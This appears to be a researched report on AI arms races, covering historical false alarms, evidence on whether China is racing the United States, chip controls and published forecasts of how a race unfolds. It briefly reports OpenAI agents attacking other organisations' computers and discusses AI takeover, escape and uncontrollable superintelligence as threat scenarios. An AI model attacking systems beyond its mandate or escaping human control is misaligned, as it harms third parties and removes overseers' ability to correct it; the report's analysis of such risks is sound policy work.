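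DARPA did not achieve machine intelligence either. It cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant, and ended the programme in 1993 without any public review. But the work on speech recognition met or exceeded its goals, university researchers gained a service that made chips to their designs, and the navy got two planning systems that it used. Supporters say that a logistics program called DART saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all of DARPA's AI spending under the programme. Roland and Shiman report this claim but give no accounts to support it.

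American companies and researchers also increased their lead over Japan during those ten years. DARPA deserves only part of the credit, because many other programmes contributed and Japan was going the wrong way in any case.

DARPA might also have used the money for other research. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web during the same period with almost no financial support, and wonders what might have happened if the programme had paid for research on networks. Kahn had wanted networking to be a central part of the programme, but a colleague kept it out until the late 1980s.

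This false alarm did the least damage of the three. Most of the money went into general research that was useful whether or not Japan succeeded, whereas the earlier scares had sped up the development of weapons that could destroy cities.

### The Soviet bomb of 1949

American officials have also underestimated a rival. After the Second World War they expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Spies had given Soviet scientists a great deal of information from the Manhattan Project, so a programme that began as a defence against a German bomb helped the Soviet Union build its own. Officials who remembered this surprise had some reason to guess high about how many missiles the Soviet Union would build after it tested its first ICBM in 1957.

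Belfield mentions the 1949 test only briefly, and a reader objected that the essay draws its lessons from the cases that suit it. This is a serious problem for any list of false alarms, because such a list can't show how often alarms are false in general. Three false alarms would be an excellent record if governments had raised 40 alarms about rivals' weapons in the twentieth century, but a terrible one if they had raised only four.

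A fair test would need a list of cases chosen without regard to how they ended. The list would have to include alarms that proved correct, such as, perhaps, the race to build large battleships before the First World War, and threats that nobody noticed in time. If it left out the missed threats, ignoring every warning would look like the safest policy, because that policy never produces a false alarm.

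Even with a complete list, it would be hard to decide which cases count. Germany was considering a bomb until June 1942, so the scientists' fear was reasonable for almost three years and wrong for the next three. The missile gap was an error about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have and when. Preparation may also scare a rival off, which looks the same as a false alarm. Deterrence does not explain these two cases, because Germany's leaders had their own reasons to stop and the Soviet Union's first missile was too clumsy to deploy widely.

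Belfield accepted most of this criticism. He replied that the essay was meant as a cautionary tale and could not show whether mistaken races are more common than missed ones. He suspects that mistaken races are more common, because it is officials' job to be fearful and because arms manufacturers and armed forces get more money when a threat looks large. The 1960 missile forecasts fit that suspicion, but the forecast of a Soviet bomb in ten years does not.

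### What the decision-makers could have known

Another reader accused Belfield of hindsight. In 1941 nobody in Washington knew what Hitler would decide the next year, and a murderous regime might have become the only one with atomic bombs. After Sputnik, the Soviet Union did seem likely to dominate in rockets. The reader argued that when the evidence is poor, a government should weigh how bad each outcome would be, and that doubting the threat is not automatically the cautious choice.

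Belfield largely agrees. The essay says that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante" (judged by what they knew at the time), and the article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists drops the "arguably". The objection therefore works as a defence of the people who started the Manhattan Project and, to a lesser extent, of those who called for more missiles in 1957.

Ignorance doesn't excuse what happened once better evidence arrived. The bomb project continued after late 1944 and the missile build-up continued after September 1961, though by then officials no longer had to guess. Nor does ignorance excuse Cooper, who used the Japanese threat to get money from Congress without believing in it. In that case, only the members of Congress could plead ignorance, and DARPA could have told them the truth.

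### Belfield's lessons for AI

Belfield worried that well-meaning AI experts would one day believe in an "AGI gap". They might decide that a dangerous rival had more than a 10 percent chance of building AGI first, and call for a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which would have cost about $84 billion a year in 2022. If the rival was not racing, the project would mainly bring dangerous AI sooner, before anyone had made it safe. Belfield thought that fear of a Chinese project was the most likely cause. *The Manhattan Trap* takes its title from a proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project made two years later.

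Belfield's main advice is to make sure there is a race before joining it. Governments could watch for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, track where chips are and what they are used for, follow public spending and use spies. Such information can be very valuable. Germany gave up on building a bomb more than two years before Rotblat heard about it, and the Soviet Union decided not to race about three years before satellites revealed its choice. Belfield and Ruhl argue that with good intelligence in 1942, the United States could have spent the bomb project's money on other war production.

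Belfield also distrusts secrecy, because people who cannot see the evidence for a threat cannot challenge it. Officials classified the 1961 estimate above Top Secret, which helped the myth persist after they had stopped believing it. Secret information can also mislead the people who have it. Ellsberg joined RAND in his late twenties and worked 70-hour weeks on the missile gap. He turned down a generous pension scheme because he did not expect to live long enough to collect. He later wrote that his security clearances had been his "undoing", since they made him and his colleagues sure of a threat that did not exist. Belfield sees the same urgency and sense of mission among people who work on AI risk. Secrecy does the most harm when it keeps an estimate from people who might find the error, but the programme that uncovered this one, Corona, was also secret.

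The remaining advice is that experts should not give up their power too easily. Governments needed physicists to build the bomb, and they need AI researchers to build AGI. One reader replied that Szilard and Einstein had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong purpose. Belfield answered that experts have two chances to use it well. They can refuse to campaign for a race when their only reason is that it seems inevitable, and they can leave when they discover that there is no rival.

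Refusing may not be enough to prevent a race. In 1949 Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leading physicists opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. The government overruled them, and they kept working in the programme. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* used their influence earlier and in larger numbers, but they too stayed in their jobs.

Belfield's main advice may be harder to follow with AI than it was with missiles. The AI researcher Missy Cummings, whom Belfield and Ruhl cite, warns that a country can easily fake progress in AI, and that others may then spend heavily to copy something that does not work. Khrushchev's bluff lasted about four years, until the United States could look for the missiles with cameras. Satellite photographs of a data centre do not show how capable its models are or whether their owners are trying to win a race.

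## Whether China is racing the United States to more capable AI

Outsiders know more about Chinese AI than the CIA knew about Soviet missiles in 1957, because most Chinese laboratories publish their models for anyone to download and test. They know much less about what China intends. There are three main hypotheses:

- China is racing to build superintelligence before the United States. If so, its plans should name the goal and pay for it, the state should gather scarce chips into a few enormous training projects, and laboratories should become more secretive as they get closer.
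- China is competing mainly to deploy AI across its economy and armed forces. Official targets should then concern factories, robots and users, and a cheap model that is good enough should matter more than the best one.
- China is following closely and would speed up if it saw an opening. This predicts a short, fairly steady lag, a good deal of copying, and a burst of effort if American companies stumbled or chips became easier to buy.

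It is hard to tell whether China is racing the United States to more capable AI, following it, or focusing on deployment. A country that is racing but short of chips can look just like one that is following, and a country that cares only about deployment still needs good models. The Chinese government and Chinese companies may also want different things.

### Plans, budgets and speeches

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the fullest case that China is racing. Its evidence begins with a 2017 national plan and a state-backed institute for general AI that opened in Beijing in 2020. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. That August the cabinet issued an "AI+" plan with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

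Much of this case depends on translation. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, and Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks it was safe to assume that meaning in 2017. Xi's 2025 remarks were about AI in general. The passages that the Jamestown Foundation quotes from the AI+ plan concern agents, scientific models and public services, and the foundation's other evidence includes an AI applications contest in Inner Mongolia. All of this is at least as consistent with an effort to deploy AI as with a race to build more capable AI.

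China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is stronger evidence. It calls on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" and treats general-purpose models as a separate track. But its executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and the government's AI agenda for 2026 still puts deployment targets first. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not yet convinced.

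Spending also suggests that China is not racing the United States. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, while The Guardian's *China Lags Behind the U.S. in AI Frontier* (2026) puts China's investment in AI infrastructure at $100 billion. The two figures may not cover the same things or the same period, and a chip shortage could also be holding Chinese spending down. Still, a government that thought its survival depended on superintelligence would probably try to spend more.

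In a rare public speech on AI in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI must remain "always under human control" and called for measures to "forestall loss of control" (*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, 2026). In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI in particular. Arcesati adds that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, so Xi may not have had runaway superintelligence in mind.

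Another explanation, from Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group in the same forum, is that Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged, and took more interest in it as the models approached the frontier. Lu can't yet say whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

Even a sincere fear of losing control would not show that China is holding back, since Altman and Amodei have expressed the same fear for years while building frontier models. The rest of Xi's speech is slightly more informative, as it dealt with industry, open-source software and help for developing countries, including 5,000 training places and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. That fits a focus on deploying AI, but a leader addressing foreign guests would be unlikely to announce a plan to dominate them. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns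 against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took Xi's presence as a sign that Beijing wanted to make AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy.

### What the laboratories aim for

"China does not appear to be racing towards AGI," according to The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (September 2025). That same month, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Brookings treats Wu and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as exceptions among Chinese developers.

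Qian finds that the exceptions are multiplying. The heads of Z.ai and MiniMax and several leading scientists talk about how to reach AGI. Some of this talk is salesmanship. Zhang Peng of Z.ai described his route to AGI in an interview just before the company went public. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of $65 billion by July 2026. To sustain that valuation, Z.ai needs investors to believe it will grow far beyond its current business.

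Many of these people also mean something different by AGI than American laboratories, which mostly expect AI to improve itself by writing code and doing research. Zhang describes a model that acts in the physical world through a body, learns from what happens and then tries again. Robots gather experience slowly, so AI would improve much more slowly this way than through software alone. Qian suggests that the idea appeals to Chinese researchers partly because it relies less on computing power, which they lack, and more on the factories they have.

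Yet some Chinese laboratories are already doing what Americans would call early recursive self-improvement, without using the term. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 percent of its newly committed code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Coding tools are useful whatever a company believes about AGI, so this doesn't prove a race either. But analysts who count how often Chinese documents mention AGI could overestimate or underestimate how much China is racing.

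The best evidence against a secret sprint is that Chinese laboratories publish so many of their models. A laboratory that expected a decisive advantage from its best model would be foolish to publish it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for the congressional commission that had earlier proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, says that China has gone "all in" on open source. Wide use helps developers improve their models, which attracts more users. By March 2026 people had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

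China could move away from open source. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China notes in DigiChina's forum that larger models cost more to train, which makes selling access more attractive than giving the weights away, and that more powerful models are riskier to release. Schaefer still took Xi's speech as a sign that China wasn't ready to abandon open source.

Saying that the United States builds frontier AI while China deploys it is too simple. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* acknowledges that the contrast reflects a real difference in direction, but argues that it obscures more basic questions, including how well each country can spread AI through its economy.

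### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of a general capabilities index kept by the research group Epoch AI has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. More recent estimates of the gap range from about three to eight months, largely because they use different tests.

The most carefully documented estimate comes from a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) treated models like students and tasks like exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves it is

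*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The testers estimated abilities from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and converted them to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

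On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only two months behind. It scored 96 or 97 percent on mathematics contests, where GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100. But it scored 44 percent on a private programming test, against GPT-5.5's 78, and an estimated 32 percent on a hacking test, against 71. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and can leave out unfavorable results. *How far behind are open models?* similarly found that downloadable models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones.

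CAISI's figure is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's, even though CAISI is part of the US government, which often says it is winning. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores.

Moonshot has come closer since then. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported in October that the model had scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The 93-day lag that Raschka found in December is about half the 177-day lag of Ergo, a downloadable model from the American company Amazon.

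The lag seems to be longer in hacking, which matters more to armed forces than most skills. In November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best downloadable model for hacking. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

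| Estimate by | What it compares | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Downloadable and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | April 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI | Downloadable and closed models, hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
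| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | November 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and proprietary models | December 2026 | 3 months |

Some reports make the gap sound smaller by giving it as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found a 2.7 percent difference between the two countries' top models. A difference of that size can still take months to close.

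The length of the lead affects how long American companies can delay without losing it, so a plan that works only for a short lead or only for a long one is risky. The ninety days of testing that Trump rejected would take up almost all of a three-month lead but little more than a third of an eight-month one.

If China is following the United States rather than racing it, Chinese models should lag for years without closing the gap. Chinese developers should also rely heavily on distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, because a follower has a leader to copy and a laboratory in front does not. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless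 and said that many AI companies use the technique. But China would also lag and copy if it were racing with too few chips.

### Whether chip controls buy time

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has revised the rules many times. In April 2025 it banned even the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, but it has since loosened its controls more than once. Throughout this period, Chinese laboratories could still rent time on Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

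A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this remote access, which Amodei wanted to end. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release still arrived three months behind the frontier, a one-year gap would leave Moonshot's best model 15 months behind just before the next release, instead of nine. American companies could use that time for safety work. But by early December the rule was barely two weeks old, and Moonshot has a reason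 to exaggerate the delay if it hopes officials will relent.

Critics think the controls make the rivalry worse. Like Werner, The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the controls provoke Chinese retaliation and could endanger Taiwan. It cites Huawei's efforts to build a Chinese supply chain for AI chips as a sign that China is hard to hold back. It also argues that the controls block progress on international safety rules, which cannot work without China.

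Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, also doubts that the best American strategy is to go as fast as possible while denying China chips. The two opinions are not wholly separate, because Graylin and the Cairo Review essay's author have written together on the subject.

Both sides could be right, because the controls can slow the next few Chinese models while giving China more reason to make its own chips. The delay they have caused can't be measured, because the seven-month average lag covers almost the whole period of the controls and nobody knows what the lag would have been without them. The controls haven't stopped the two governments from talking. The remote-access rule took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told ABC News that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation would look like if Washington wants help with frontier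 safety while restricting access to frontier computing power.

### How China heard the calls to slow down

Two days after Amodei's September essay, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody's interest. In an editorial, the state-run newspaper Global Times had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

A longer Global Times article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), extended the charge to Amodei's American opponents. It quoted Chinese experts who said that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, while Amodei wanted a slowdown and tighter chip controls. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said of the slowdown, "No company will actually slow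 down. They all want others to slow down."

The charge is partly true. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and in the same essay he asked for limits on China and restraint from American companies. But a wish to contain China doesn't explain why he wanted outside evaluators inside American companies. Anthropic later delayed its own training, which was a small sacrifice but more than Ma expected.

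The article is limited evidence of Chinese thinking. A state newspaper chose whom to quote shortly before the September summit. Two of its three experts work on trade and the third on telecommunications, and none of them builds frontier models.

Gao Wen is a better guide, as director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Gao rejected the American calls at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December and said that "development is paramount". Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology.

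This makes a voluntary Chinese slowdown unlikely for now, but it doesn't show which hypothesis is true. A country that wants AI in every factory has as much reason to put development first as one racing to superintelligence. A follower has little reason to slow down while the leader is ahead, and even less if the leader wants to take away its chips.

### What would settle the matter

The public evidence is consistent with the Chinese government mainly deploying AI while Chinese laboratories follow American ones closely, with some hoping to lead. Nothing published so far shows a Chinese state project to reach superintelligence first, but outsiders could easily miss one. They can't see the models that laboratories haven't released. They don't know how many chips China has, including smuggled and rented ones, or how laboratories divide them between training and serving customers. They usually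 get only summaries of what Xi tells the Politburo.

The armed forces are even harder to observe. According to the Cairo Review essay, China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no military links. Outsiders can infer little from this about military deployment, because an army can download a published model without any connection to its maker.

Some future events would be more informative than another speech:

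| What outsiders might see | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The state takes chips from competing companies and pools them for one training project | Racing |
| Several laboratories stop publishing weights and research at about the same time | Racing, unless they need the revenue or fear misuse |
| Chips become plentiful and go mostly to customers, factories and robots | Deploying |
| Chips become plentiful and go straight into much larger training runs | Racing, or following with an opening in sight |
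| A Chinese model takes the lead and its maker then spends less on the next one | Following or deploying |

A long American slowdown would be the most revealing test. If China cared mainly about deployment, its laboratories would have little reason to change their pace. If China were following the United States, it would close the gap and then either slow down, with nobody left to copy, or use the chance to take the lead. If it were racing, it would catch up and keep going. But a follower and a racer would look much the same until China caught up, so American companies would have to give up their whole lead to find out which it was.

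## Whether the form of a race can be foreseen

A long American slowdown would show what kind of race China is in, but governments have to plan before then. A forecast of the race's form has five parts that anyone can check later: who competes, which scarce resource they compete for, how secretly they work, how fast AI improves, and what prompts calls for restraint.

People have made such forecasts for more than a decade. According to Tomasik, Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that competing projects would make AI less safe because they could not share what they learned about controlling it. The signatories of the 2015 open letter feared a race in autonomous weapons. The investor Kai-Fu Lee argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that plentiful data would favour China. Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to win, predicted in 2024 that the government would end up running the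 American effort. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed forecast, a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent.

| Forecast | Right by December 2026 | Wrong or doubtful by December 2026 | Not yet due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014: competing projects that cannot share safety insights | Several companies compete and test models more hastily | Outsiders cannot tell how much safety knowledge the companies withhold | No date given |
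| Open letter, 2015: a race in autonomous weapons | Both sides in Ukraine use autonomous drones, and the Pentagon wants far more money for them | The main contest is over general-purpose models | No date given |
| Lee, 2018: data will favour China | China is the closest rival to the United States | Chips are scarcer than data, and American models still lead | No date given |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: a government-run project | An AI hacking incident alarmed the industry | Nobody can confirm the predicted leak of key breakthroughs to China by mid-2026 | The project itself, by late 2026 to 2028 |
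| *AI 2027*, 2025 | A private American leader, close rivals, and a Chinese industry short of chips | No public sign that China is nationalising AI research | In 2027, China steals a leading model and AI research runs away |

### Who competes, and for what

Tomasik, writing between 2013 and 2016, expected the US military to confiscate the leading AI project at some point from a company such as Google or Facebook. He cited Altman, who thought governments would probably commit more resources than any private company once they took the technology seriously. Neither gave a date, so their predictions can't yet be shown to be wrong.

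In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner wrote that a government project would be under way by "late 26/27/28". The labs might merge more or less voluntarily, without being nationalised, and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site. In early December 2026 the companies are still competing, and the White House accord calls for safety teams and auditors, not a merger, but the forecast still has about two years to come true. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes a similar step in early 2027, when the government would start treating AI companies like defence contractors. Miles Brundage has been closer so far. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he assumed in 2025 that companies would stay in the lead with growing help from the state.

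The philosopher David Chalmers foresaw the international contest as early as 2010. In a footnote that Tomasik quotes, he recalled asking cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might stop AI because of its dangers. They thought not, because a foreign power might then build it first. Chalmers concluded that an arms race was possible, and used China as the example.

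Lee also picked the right competitors. He expected AI to concentrate wealth in "a few companies in China and the United States". But he was wrong about which resource would be scarce. "If data is the new oil, then China is the new Saudi Arabia," he said. China had weaker privacy rules, and he thought that deep learning (the training of large neural networks) now needed engineers more than inventors and that China had plenty of engineers. Deep learning still underlies frontier AI. But language models first learn from huge amounts of internet text, which American companies can collect as easily as Chinese ones, while advanced chips have been much harder for China to get.

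Kokotajlo and colleagues were right about computing power. They expected China to have about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and its leading company to be about six months behind. Parrack's ratio of nine to one would give China 10 percent of the two countries' combined total, and recent estimates of the lag range from three to eight months. But much of this was already true in April 2025, so they mainly had to predict that it would last.

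In its boldest prediction for 2026, AI 2027 said that China would begin to nationalise AI research that summer. The best researchers would gradually join a collective led by DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. The collective would soon use almost half the country's AI computing power and build a giant data centre at a nuclear power station. There is no public evidence that nationalisation has begun.

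### Secrecy and speed

Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the public's knowledge of AI to fall further and further behind what companies had built for their own use, but the outcome has been more mixed. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, then published its findings on 5 November. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain why Anthropic's models were improving so quickly. The public version omits the evidence for this important conclusion, so outsiders could not fully check it.

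Forecasts about spying are even harder to score. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period has ended. Chinese developers did learn quickly from American ones, but the known cases mostly involved studying released models or training on their outputs. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jérémie and Edouard Harris, says that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. Because successful spies keep their thefts secret, Aschenbrenner's prediction may have come true without anyone being able to show it.

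Speed is easier to measure, yet the *AI 2027* team has repeatedly changed its mind about it. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to 75 percent. They had expected a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat their forecast. They were grading their own work, but they published every numerical prediction with its result.

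In the spring, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change.

METR then reported that Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year on a combined index of tests since October 2025, 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15. METR guessed that AI was now responsible for about 80 percent of the increase, enough on its own to make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, admitted that their most aggressive forecast in August had given this speedup less than a 4 percent chance. They judged it to be five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario, which they had thought too fast nine months earlier.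 They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027.

METR's estimate comes from one company, and from tests that mostly have clear goals and checkable answers. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times. But other forecasters had been too cautious as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. This does not show that they will be right about the next 18 months, because someone who always predicts rapid progress would also do well in a period of rapid progress.

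### What prompts calls for restraint

Aschenbrenner expected the first "genuinely terrifying demonstrations" of AI, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own, to change minds. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations' computers. He predicted the response less well. He thought frightened officials would ask whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Instead, company leaders asked for a slower pace, and the president turned them down. Aschenbrenner had seen that labs would have to coordinate to spend part of their lead on safety, but he feared that competition would push them all to race ahead.

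A measurement can prompt calls for restraint too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that after METR's report, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Lifland and colleagues also called for a pause or a substantial slowdown. Nobody had been hurt and no model had escaped, but they were alarmed by a graph that outsiders would not have seen if Anthropic had refused to give METR access.

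### Why the form is hard to foresee

New methods can change which resource is scarce. In AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler lists several, including some that reduce the computing power developers need and others that let a model reason for longer before it answers. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess in February 2026 was that no company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. If they were right, the size of the largest training run was a poor measure of the race, because it barely grew during a year of rapid progress. The scarce resource may change again if AI replaces human researchers in 2027, since developers would then depend less on talented people and more on the chips that run the AI.

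Rivals also hide what they have. Sarah Kreps points out that a missile is visible, whereas progress in AI is in data, private code and computer clusters. Lifland and Kokotajlo could not rule out that a company had secretly done a larger training run. Drexler adds that a government may not know what its rival has stolen. In 2023 the United States discovered Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside American infrastructure for years. Secrecy within a government can also keep its own analysts from learning how much their side knows.

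Forecasts can also change the events they predict. *America's Superintelligence Project* reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay brought the idea into the mainstream. Five months after the essay, a congressional commission recommended such a project. The commission may have had other reasons, but the essay at least made the proposal easier to take seriously.

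Rivals also read these forecasts. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* describes an article that a Chinese technology outlet, 新智元 (New Intelligence Era), published less than a day after *AI 2027* appeared. The article's summary of the timeline left out everything about China. The same outlet wrote the article on the November update that 凤凰网 published two days after the update.

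Tomasik worried in 2013, after a friend suggested it, that publicity might make governments start racing sooner. He decided the risk was small because popular films already featured very powerful AI, and because governments that thought about it decades ahead would have time to negotiate. The second reason no longer holds if the forecasts for 2027 are right.

A warning can also prevent the thing it predicts. If companies slow down because of the November update, AI will not surpass the best human researchers in 2027, and the forecast will look wrong because people listened to it. Lifland and colleagues allow for this by assuming that nobody deliberately slows down by much. This assumption makes the forecast fairer but harder to test, because people could disagree about whether a six-week delay at one company counts.

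### Whether uncertainty favours cooperation

Drexler thinks that no amount of intelligence-gathering or investment will remove this uncertainty, and that governments should make use of it. No country can be confident of winning an AI race, because it cannot know what its rival has, which methods will work next or how new weapons will perform in a war. Certainty would be dangerous anyway, because a country sure it was losing might do something desperate, such as exploding a nuclear weapon at high altitude to destroy its rival's data centres, in the hope that the rival would not respond by attacking cities.

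He is more confident about the long run. He expects that advanced AI will eventually let countries produce many defensive weapons and check each other's arsenals without revealing sensitive details. If both sides can expect large gains later and neither can count on winning now, they have good reason to cooperate. They could begin with joint work on safety standards and verification, since neither side would have to give up its present position to do it.

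A government that can't tell whether its rival is close to a breakthrough could accept Drexler's argument and still build faster, treating a larger programme as insurance. The result would be a security dilemma. Drexler warns that what one country considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. He also says that countries could continue an arms race for some time before making a "late pivot" to cooperation, so his argument does not rule out racing in the short term.

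Uncertainty can make a government more or less willing to race, depending on what the government is uncertain about. Doubt about the technology makes a lead less valuable, and in Roussel and colleagues' model it makes states more willing to pause. Doubt about the rival's intentions can have the opposite effect. In the earlier stag hunt with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a side that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back would race. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the same side would hold back, because winning alone is much less attractive. Drexler's case is therefore strongest where governments already believe that winning would be dangerous. Elsewhere, it depends on reducing doubt about the rival, for example through the verification he recommends.

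### Planning for several futures

Instead of betting on one forecast, planners can prepare for several. In March 2025 the Canadian government and a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), held a one-day workshop in Ottawa for about 30 officials, researchers and people from industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota (2026), in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe how they built its scenarios from three variables. AI could follow any of five paths by 2030, from a stall to superintelligence. People could either control it or not. And the frontier could have many competitors, two or three, or only one. That makes 30 combinations, from which they chose five:

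- **AI stall:** AI barely improves, but people adopt it widely.
- **Precarious precipice:** AI gets close to human ability across the board, and a breakthrough could come at any time.
- **Hypercompetition:** two or more companies or states control superintelligent AI.
- **Hyperpower:** only one does.
- **Rogue superintelligence:** nobody can control it.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose these scenarios because they raise neglected dangers, not because they are likely. They doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence by 2030, but they included two scenarios in which someone does, because some companies and officials are counting on it.

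The workshop participants' worries depended heavily on who was competing. When they imagined companies in control of rival superintelligences, they worried about the profit motive, monopoly and sudden nationalisation. With two governments in control, they worried instead about cyberwar and about leaders who misjudge which side is ahead. Antitrust law might help in a race between companies but would do nothing in one between governments.

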